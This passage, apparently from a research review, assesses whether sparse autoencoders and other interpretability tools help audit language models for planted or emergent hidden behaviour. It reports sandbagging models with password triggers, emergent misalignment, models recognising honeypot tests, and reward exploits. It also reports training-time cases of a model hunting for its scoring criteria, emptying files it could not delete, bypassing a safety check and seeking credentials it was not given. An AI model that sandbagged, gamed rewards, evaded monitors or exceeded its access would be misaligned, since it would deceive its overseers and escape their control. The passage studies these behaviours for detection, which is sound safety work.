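One of the models expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The agent discovered this in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with SAE features. Features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems led the agent to ask about AI policy until it found that the model expressed scepticism only about rules for AI.

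This is the sort of help people hope to get from SAEs, since a few features suggested a subject the agent would probably not have raised by itself. If the nine successes were spread randomly over the 32 runs, a gap this large in favour of SAEs would occur less than 1% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked the example from 56 models, so luck could still have played a part. The model was also one of the 12 they had used to tune the SAE filter.

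Other tools did better on the same model. The auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the prompting tools each led to 15 successes. The SAE was useful here, but an auditor with those tools wouldn't have needed it.

Another planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Two models had it, one trained on conversations and the other on documents. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped the agent find it. The SAE tool's fixed questions were unlikely to trigger it, as with other behaviours that have narrow triggers. A prompting tool that made the models write messages as if they were the user succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on one model and 15 of 16 on the other, because the models invented users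 who said they worked at Anthropic.

### Why evidence doesn't always lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools gave good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Agents often don't use a tool, or use it badly. They left one of the prompting tools unused in two thirds of the runs where it was available. They also tended to force a model to begin its reply with words it would probably have produced anyway.

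Tools can distract an agent from approaches that would have worked. One set of agents could read summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. Those that did questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to explore ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Overall, agents with access to Petri succeeded in 30.9% of runs, a lower rate than agents with no extra tool.

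Finally, recognising evidence is easier than working out what it is evidence for. Suppose a list of features suggests 20 subjects, one of which is right, and the agent has time to investigate five. A judge who already knows the behaviour will spot the right subject and call the list useful. An agent that picks five at random will investigate that subject only a quarter of the time, and will still have to work out what the model does with it.

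The competitive-programming feature mentioned earlier is an example. Its connection to the hardcoding is obvious to someone who already knows about the hardcoding, but an agent that doesn't could take the feature as a sign that the model had trained on a lot of programming problems, or see no significance in it at all.

Agents also misread evidence from tools other than SAEs. For the model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, the Petri summaries described this change plainly, but agents mistook it for flattery and missed the behaviour.

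The SAE tool's fixed questions probably widened the gap, because the agent received the same features whatever it suspected, while the best prompting tools accepted a hint about what to try next. The comparison tested only one way of giving SAE features to an agent, and an interactive version might do better.

Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may need less help with their tools. But a better agent would get more out of every tool, including ordinary chat, so SAEs wouldn't necessarily become more useful relative to the others.

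### A game about hidden abilities

Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities, for example by doing badly on purpose in a safety test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to find out which ones. The sandbagging models performed normally only when a certain password was present, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability.

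One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on many tasks. The other, Oak, did badly only on computer-security puzzles. Oak's password was a layout change, and it performed normally when the tool description was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. An auditor who discarded every formatting feature would have had little chance of noticing this trigger in a list of features.

After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit to release. After another 80 hours with training allowed, it got two right. The most useful method was to train a model on one correct solution and see how much it improved. This restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers, though Taylor and colleagues tested it on Oak's security puzzles only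 after the game. It also improved some of the honest models, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The team didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, knowing the answers, Taylor and colleagues applied a public SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbaggers, which were both versions of that model. They ran 100 ordinary chat requests and counted how often each feature was among the ten strongest. These were the top five in the original model and in Cedar, with shortened labels:

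| Original model | Requests | Cedar | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and logical reasoning | 20 | Explaining a programming error | 100 |
| Grammatical connectors and lists | 10 | Indonesian and Malay grammar | 81 |
| Completing a polished statement | 10 | Careful language with hedging | 68 |
| Children's scheduled activities | 9 | Giving a structured list | 28 |
| Completing multiple-choice answers | 8 | Percentage signs and template markers | 27 |

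Features for errors and hedging might seem to fit a model that makes mistakes on purpose, and Taylor and colleagues regard them as potentially suspicious. Oak also had a prominent feature for rejecting user requests, although the requests were harmless.

The feature labelled as Indonesian and Malay grammar is a reason to doubt that reading. It fired on 81 of 100 ordinary requests, and it's hard to believe that so many had anything to do with those languages. More likely, the extra training had changed when the feature fired, so its label no longer described it. The same could be true of the programming-error feature, which was among the strongest on every request.

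Both sandbaggers had learned to imitate the same weaker model, and several of the same features were prominent in both. Those features might reflect the imitation or the extra training rather than the hiding of abilities. Taylor and colleagues would have needed an honest model with similar training on the same base model to distinguish these explanations. The three honest models in the game were built on other base models, and the team did not run SAEs on any of them.

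The original model's strongest feature on the tests from the game also looked suspicious. It was labelled as the model explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although the model never explicitly refused. An auditor who saw this feature in an unknown model might have concluded that the model was sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues also examined a feature for admitting that information might be incorrect. This feature's increase from ordinary chat to the tests was larger in Cedar than in the original model, but its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar sandbagged on each test. In Oak, it was about equally strong with and without the password, whereas a feature that tracked sandbagging should have weakened when the password was present.

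They remain "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the auditing team. The evidence that SAEs would have helped seems weaker than this division suggests. The labels looked suspicious to people who already knew the answer, an honest model produced a similar label, and the feature they checked most closely did not track Oak's sandbagging.

During the game, a simpler method did correctly warn about Cedar. The team had trained a classifier to tell honest statements from deceptive ones by their activations, and its scores for Cedar were high across many tests. The team didn't trust the classifier enough to act on those scores. One problem was that wording interfered with this method too. The classifier also fired on double negatives, which the other team had trained into two of the models partly for that reason.

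### Are planted behaviours too easy to read?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, often on a narrow set of texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this narrow training makes the behaviour unusually easy to find inside the model.

They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the planted subject. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation, then averaged over the texts:

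δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Even on unrelated text, δ often revealed the planted subject. It should contain little there if fine-tuning affected only that subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, converting δ into tokens gave words like "Culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about baking methods if a multiple of δ was added to its activations.

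Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and let it question the models up to five times. It identified at least the broad subject or nature of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method uses subtraction and no SAE, so finding the subject of narrow fine-tuning among SAE features is weak evidence that an auditor needs a dictionary.

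*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the features for narrow behaviours were easy to read. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They removed the part of the activations that an existing dictionary could explain and trained a new SAE on the rest. The top features fired on text such as "signature mousse cakes". Suppressing these features while the model wrote cut the rate at which the planted objectives appeared from 100% to zero.

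That is good evidence that the features drive the behaviour, but weaker evidence that they would help an auditor discover it. The researchers trained the SAE on conversations in which the model promoted the dessert, and found the features by comparing these with control conversations. An auditor with the same conversations could have read the dessert's name in them.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict those texts better by always representing baking, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts and two better at predicting ordinary text.

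Mixing unrelated texts into the fine-tuning data removes most of the effect. With one unrelated text for every fine-tuning text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, but some models learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

This affects the studies above to different degrees:

| Study | Unrelated text in the training | Likely effect on SAE results |
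|---|---|---|
| First secret-word study | None described | Could be inflated |
| Three kinds of secret | Ten times as much as the text that taught the secret | Probably small |
| AuditBench, trained on conversations | Equal amounts | Probably small |
| AuditBench, trained on documents | None described | Could be inflated |

In an earlier draft of their study with three kinds of secret, Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed in unrelated conversations, and the methods that read activations were unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. Similarly, in AuditBench, tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on models trained on documents. But the best prompting tool also did far better on those models, so they may simply be easier to audit by any method.

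The objection casts more doubt on the successes of SAEs than on their failures. The rise from one to eight runs out of 16 came from a model trained on documents, where readable traces are most likely. If SAEs add little even to audits of models like these, there is no obvious reason to expect them to help more when a behaviour has left fainter traces. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise in more complex training to be spread more widely through the activations, which would make them harder to find.

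However, models with planted behaviours may also lack features that an SAE could detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that Cedar and Oak learned to underperform as a reflex and may have no concept of themselves as doing so. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might have to represent the plan, the test and the people it meant to mislead, and features for these could be easier to find than traces of a trained reflex.

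## What have sparse features revealed about behaviours nobody planted?

When nobody planted a behaviour, researchers have no known answer to check a suspicious feature label against, so they need other evidence. They can steer the feature and observe what changes, or count how often the model does what the label suggests.

### Persona features

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious in general. Betley and colleagues first saw it after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank.

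To find out what had changed inside the models, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked features by how much their average strength had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
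4. They read the passages on which those ten fired.

The most powerful of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on the speech of morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. Many of the ten stay active over long stretches of text, even on tokens with no obvious link to the concept. One would expect this of semantic features, but it is weaker evidence than a test with reworded passages.

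The toxic persona feature ranked only tenth by increase, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. Someone who read only the top 50 labels would have seen two of the ten.

Steering confirmed that the features affect behaviour. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

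The rise in the toxic persona feature separated misaligned from aligned models perfectly, even when measured on a single question. The ranking had come from nine of those misaligned models, which makes this result less surprising. Diluting the bad examples with good ones gave a better test. The feature had already risen when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when 75% of the code examples or 25% of the health advice examples were bad. The feature also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

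A feature can reveal a problem before a standard test does, at least when someone already knows which feature to watch. Finding the feature without that knowledge is harder. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, where an auditor might well have noticed them. But to identify which features caused the behaviour, they had to grade answers for a behaviour they already knew about, and they describe their case as relatively straightforward to audit.

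Reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona". This is separate evidence that supports the persona explanation, but it also means that someone could have arrived at the idea by reading the reasoning, without an SAE.

The finding has held up on four open models, on which Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) investigates cause by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned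 training and comparing them with random directions. It also tests persona separately from style, since the two tend to be entangled in activations.

### A feature for the start of a reply

Bad-advice training also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes the feature that weakened most. On web pages, it fires on clear explanatory writing. In chats, it fires most strongly on the marker token that opens each assistant message, where it is the strongest feature. Strengthening it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

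Of all the features whose activation had fallen, this one did the most to restore good behaviour. But a label based on chats might well read "start of the assistant's reply", and an auditor filtering out formatting would then discard the feature. Weakening features like this one in the original model did much less to make it misaligned, so they seem to protect against bad behaviour, but losing them doesn't seem to be enough to cause it.

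### Which features led to a particular answer?

A feature can change a lot during fine-tuning without causing the behaviour in question, and outside auditors often have no earlier model to compare with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, address both problems by comparing good and bad answers from one model to the same prompt. As SHIFT does, they estimate each feature's effect from the slope of the loss, but relative to the feature's average level instead of zero:

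attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the slope of the loss on the answer. The loss is low when the model finds the answer likely. If the activation along d is 3, the average along d is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.5, the attribution is 1. They average the attribution over the prompt, then subtract the good answer's average from the bad answer's.

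Two tests compared ranking features by attribution with ranking them by change in strength. One used a model with emergent misalignment and 35 pairs of answers, and the other used a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't and 148 pairs. In both tests, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in strength. The results also show the usual effect of steering with random features, which makes the comparison more convincing.

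Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that steering with the same feature produced the largest increases in both misalignment (53%) and undue agreement (40%) of any feature they tested. GPT-5 described the passages that activate it as long political argument. But the tokens it promotes include "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produces inflammatory text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Someone investigating undue agreement would have had little reason to keep the feature based on GPT-5's description alone.

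The method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it can explain a problem that someone has noticed but can't find a new one.

### Is a feature really new?

A comparison that uses one ordinary SAE can only find changes along directions already in its dictionary. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for two models together. On each token, a feature has one strength f but two directions, one per model:

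base activation ≈ f₁·d₁(base) + f₂·d₂(base) + … + offset

chat activation ≈ f₁·d₁(chat) + f₂·d₂(chat) + … + offset

The directions here can have any length, and the length of a feature's direction in each model shows how much the feature contributes to that model. If the length is zero in the base model, chat training appears to have created the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look new. For each feature, the penalty is its activation strength times the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors in the two models.

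Suppose a feature always fires at strength 1, and its true lengths are 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. With a penalty weight of 2, the best lengths are each shorter by 1, so they become 1 and 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although its true length in the base model is half that in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which a feature shared by both models is split into two model-specific ones. A shared feature with length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also add 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and the researchers found pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

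To catch such cases, they found the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best rebuilds the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, an L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, most of which failed a stricter form of this test. Most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length directly, and two separate features use two places in the sparsity budget where a shared one uses one.

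A causal test supported the same conclusion. The researchers added chat features to the base model's activations, let the chat model finish the computation, and measured how far its predictions were from normal. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by length did not identify the more useful half. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that both crosscoders failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part they rebuilt.

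Some of the new features clearly follow meaning. One reaches a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on the nearly identical "When are people scared?" But 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. A filter that discards formatting tokens would therefore miss much of what chat training adds.

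Even a feature that passes these tests may not be a new concept. A crosscoder can't distinguish something the model learned in chat training from an old feature that has begun to fire in new situations.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Before releasing its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used one SAE to compare the finished model with an early version from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, 2025). Some of the texts used in the comparison were honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

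On one set of honeypots, the feature that rose most was labelled "fake or suspicious content". Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and AI safety also rose sharply on tests for misalignment, but so did many features related to format. The top ten for the same honeypots included features for word fragments, document formatting, colons after field names in JSON and the syntax of a programming language. On ordinary chat questions, nearly all the top features were related to the layout of a conversation.

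Anthropic took the four features as a sign that the model increasingly represented the tests as artificial. The model had also begun to write more often in its replies that it was being tested, which suggested the same thing. However, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts in these honeypots, so the features couldn't simply be reflecting what the model had just written.

To see whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic subtracted 14 directions from the activations, one at a time. Ten came from SAE features and four from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. On 100 honeypots, the unaltered model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said it was being tested.

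| Direction subtracted | Mentions of being tested | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 80% | 0% |
| The 14 chosen directions | Fell significantly for all 14 | 0% to 5% for most, 8–9% at most |
| Ten random SAE features, same size | Fell less | 0% |

The results with random features make it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. The effect also depended on the scenario. Misaligned actions rose to only a few percent in tests of research sabotage and stayed at zero in tests of financial crime. Even at its worst on the honeypots, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time.

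What the main feature represents is somewhat uncertain. It promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake", so subtracting it could make the model less alert to wrongdoing in the scenario rather than to the test. Anthropic considers such a mixture unlikely because the directions don't refer to good or bad behaviour, but that argument is stronger for the pairs of prompts than for a feature that promotes "fraud". The direction for fictional as opposed to real scenarios also increased several kinds of bad behaviour in longer audits. That evidence, which didn't require an SAE, is probably the best support for Anthropic's reading.

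Anthropic also found no rise in features related to deception or secrecy, but rightly treats this as weak reassurance.

### Describing differences from the replies alone

An SAE can also compare models whose internals are not public. The researcher runs both models' replies through a third, open model and looks for features that fire more often on one model's replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this method with asking a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies, then grouping and summarising the lists. They applied both methods to replies to 1,000 real user prompts and used another 500 prompts to check the results.

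The two did about equally well on accuracy, on how often the differences appeared and on how interesting they were. But the SAE's descriptions stayed closer to the surface:

| Models compared | Language model's description | SAE's description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful acts |
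| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Uses tables to organise information | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters |

Only the language model detected that the retrained Qwen's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE was better at detecting some formatting differences, such as the newer Gemini's greater use of mathematical notation.

The Gemini comparison is the only one in the study where nobody had planted the difference. A simple count confirmed that the share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented.

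In a third comparison, neither method discovered that a model assumed its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the replies they had collected, so no method that used only those replies could have found it. This limits what the study implies about SAEs in general, because the SAE here processed finished text and had no access to anything the compared models represented but didn't write.

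### Facts that a model withholds

The censored Chinese models are a naturally occurring example of such unwritten knowledge, and researchers can check the models' answers against known facts. Casademunt and colleagues prepared 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, taking the facts from an uncensored model and verifying them with another. The two Qwen models they studied most closely sometimes answered correctly, so these models have at least some of the knowledge.

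An SAE gave a few real hints. When a question asked how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests, a feature for handing out leaflets fired. The question doesn't mention leaflets, but practitioners often hand them out. Such hints were rare, and the researchers left the SAE out of their main comparison because they found no evidence that it extracted facts effectively.

Part of the reason may be that they read features from the opening of the assistant's turn, where the text they had supplied mostly repeated the question. A model might not represent a fact until it is about to state it.

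Other approaches worked much better. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model to be honest about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts revealed across ten replies to each question from 26% to 73%.

### Cues that inflate a reward

Reward models also behave in ways nobody planned. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) studied models that score each step of a mathematical solution in *Causal Reward Adjustment*. One model gave a score of 0.973 out of 1 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

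Researchers trained SAEs on a reward model, labelled steps as normal or wrongly rewarded, and looked for features whose strength differed between the two groups. They call these features semantic, but their examples of what misleads a reward model are surface cues: style, step length and common phrases. To correct a score, they average its estimated values with the feature on and off. If a step would score 0.97 with a stock phrase and 0.37 without it, it gets 0.67 either way. This improved accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while altering random features made little difference.

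Averaging in this way assumes that the cue is unrelated to whether the step is right. If solutions containing "let's check" are correct more often because the model that wrote them actually checked, removing the effect of the phrase would also remove some evidence of correctness.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to protect legitimate cues. They first reconstruct the reward that a chatbot seems to have learned, by comparing its replies with those of the model before training. An SAE then splits each reply's score into contributions from separate features. For each feature they calculate

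z = (average contribution on replies that exploit the reward − usual average) / usual standard deviation

and flag the feature if its contribution on the exploiting replies is positive and z is above 2. A feature for helpfulness that usually adds 2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 3 on the exploiting replies has a z of only 0.4, so it survives. A feature for length that goes from 0.3 to 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has a z of 3.

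The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real ones. Of the replies that the flagged features identified as exploiting the reward, more than 90% did. Given one exploiting reply and one ordinary reply, the method ranked them correctly 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for the reward score alone. Models retrained to remove the problem stayed within 3% of their original capabilities. But all three problems, including long-windedness and excessive refusal, were known in advance, and the method needs examples of each, so these results don't show that it would discover a new one.

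The z-score can also flag a legitimate feature. If the known exploiting replies were mostly long answers to medical questions, a feature for medical caution would stand out as well. How much harm this does depends on the remedy. Take a question that needs a detailed answer:

| | Other features | Length | Original score | Length ignored | Length penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
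| Short answer | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Ignoring length keeps the detailed answer ranked first, but penalising it ranks the worse answer higher. Beigi and colleagues propose both remedies, along with two others. The penalty seems riskiest for refusals, because the same feature could be undesirable on harmless requests and appropriate on dangerous ones.

### Watching a model during training

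Anthropic used SAE features to search for such exploits while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card (2026), Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, then recorded each feature's peak activation in samples of the model's work. It flagged a sample if any feature's peak was above the 99th percentile of a reference set.

Using a threshold like this on several features produces many false alarms. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% of ordinary samples would exceed at least one threshold. Anthropic therefore had Claude sort the flagged samples into groups and drop those where the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying groups.

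In one sample, a feature for "strategic manipulation" fired as the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work, which it eventually found. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active.

People confirmed what happened by reading the written record, where the search for the scoring criteria was visible. They used the features to choose which records to read. That is useful when there are too many to read, but Anthropic doesn't compare the method with a language model reading the same records, or estimate how many cases the method missed.

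A feature's meaning is harder to confirm when the feature seems to show what the model thinks of its own actions. In one case, a safety check blocked a dangerous setting, and the model wrote a workaround. Features for secrecy and breaking policy fired, although the text mentioned neither. A separate tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of bypassing the check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further, reporting that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

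Steering did not always show what a feature does, either. In another Mythos Preview session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was weakened, the model continued the task by ordinary means and did not consider the search. Strengthening the same feature also stopped the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase in a feature of this kind made the bad action more common, while a larger increase made it rarer. A researcher who tried only one strength could have concluded either that the feature causes the behaviour or that it prevents it.

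## Are there better tools than sparse dictionaries for this work?

Several of the studies above did as well or better without an SAE, by prompting the model, reading tokens straight from an activation, or subtracting one model's activations from another's. The best tool depends largely on what the investigator already knows. An investigator with examples of the behaviour can train a classifier to detect it, while one who doesn't know what to look for needs a method that suggests possibilities.

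### Probes for known concepts

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. The usual kind, logistic regression, learns one direction that separates positive examples from negative ones. An SAE probe takes feature strengths as input instead of the raw activations. If features correspond to concepts, it might need fewer examples or be less likely to learn an accidental pattern.

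In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations. They used 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. For each task, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token, picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those.

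They tested whether offering SAE probes alongside those five methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and measured it on another. They chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly, which can happen when a method does best on the first set by chance. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

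Sparse dictionary features usually did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to recognise sentences containing "living room". The best feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 in English. The score is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. On French translations the feature scored 0.64, not far above the 0.5 from guessing, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all, so it depended heavily on the English words.

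Another feature separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with a score of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The feature revealed this flaw in the data, but so did an ordinary probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

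One result did favour SAEs. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a probe using a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote considerably more often than a probe trained on the activations. A probe with only one feature has little capacity to fit errors in its training labels.

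### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar test, in which they trained probes to detect users' harmful intent even when a jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass the model's safety training) disguised the request. The final test used new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

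An ordinary probe was nearly perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 SAE features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the relevant information.

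Smith and colleagues would not have changed direction because of this test alone, but other groups had found similar results for probing, steering and unlearning. The few fair comparisons that favoured SAEs mostly used rather artificial tasks. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. For instance, they had found through SAE features that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which they corrected before the comparison. The correction may have helped the ordinary probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting.

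Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that all these tests start from a concept the researcher has already named. They expect SAEs to do worse on such tasks, because a rebuilt activation can't contain more information about a concept than the original. In their view, SAEs are for questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. Researchers can't use a probe to answer that question until someone has suggested a concept to test.

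The distinction is sound, and it fits the AuditBench case where features led an agent to ask about AI regulation. But it doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to discover concepts. Showing that would require comparing them with other methods that produce suggestions.

### Searching a collection of activations

HARP, the method that Balasubramanian and Feizi compared with SAEs, replaces the dictionary with a searchable collection. It stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text surrounding its token. An AI agent then interprets a new activation without seeing the text it came from:

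1. It retrieves the most similar stored activations and reads their texts.
2. It guesses what the texts have in common, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the guess, which gives a direction for the concept.
4. It removes that direction from the new activation and searches again.

Suppose an activation has 5 units along a direction for music and 2 along a perpendicular direction for sales charts. The first search will mostly return texts about music. Once the agent removes the music direction, the sales chart component is the strongest one left.

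Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a public SAE and with an activation oracle, the kind of model that answers questions about activations. All three worked on versions of Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | HARP | SAE | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling texts with a concept from closely related texts without it (0.5 is chance) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Finding a secret word, or one related to it | 73% | 51% | 80% |
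| Finding the user's gender | 94% | 72% | 91% |
| Steering towards a concept while staying fluent and relevant (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.02 | not tested |

In the test closest to discovery, each method had to list the five main concepts in a passage, given only the passage's average activation. HARP's lists covered the passages 1.9 times as well as the SAE's and 1.6 times as well as the oracle's.

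Part of that lead may come from the procedure, since HARP's agent could search repeatedly, while the SAE method turned one ranked list of features into an answer. But on the secret words, HARP beat the SAE with a single search. The comparison on summaries of US bills was also uneven. HARP did badly there until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents to its collection, and they did not update the SAE. They count the ease of updating as an advantage of HARP, since adding documents takes little work and changing an SAE means retraining it.

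Surface features are also a problem for HARP. The activations most similar to a given one often come from the same punctuation mark or common word, and these crowd out more informative results. HARP therefore removes the most dominant directions before each search and can skip results at punctuation, function words and special tokens. Like the filters for SAE features, this risks hiding some results that an auditor would want to see when looking for a trigger like Oak's, which was a change of indentation.

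### Descriptions in place of features

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

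- The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt, and writes a description z.
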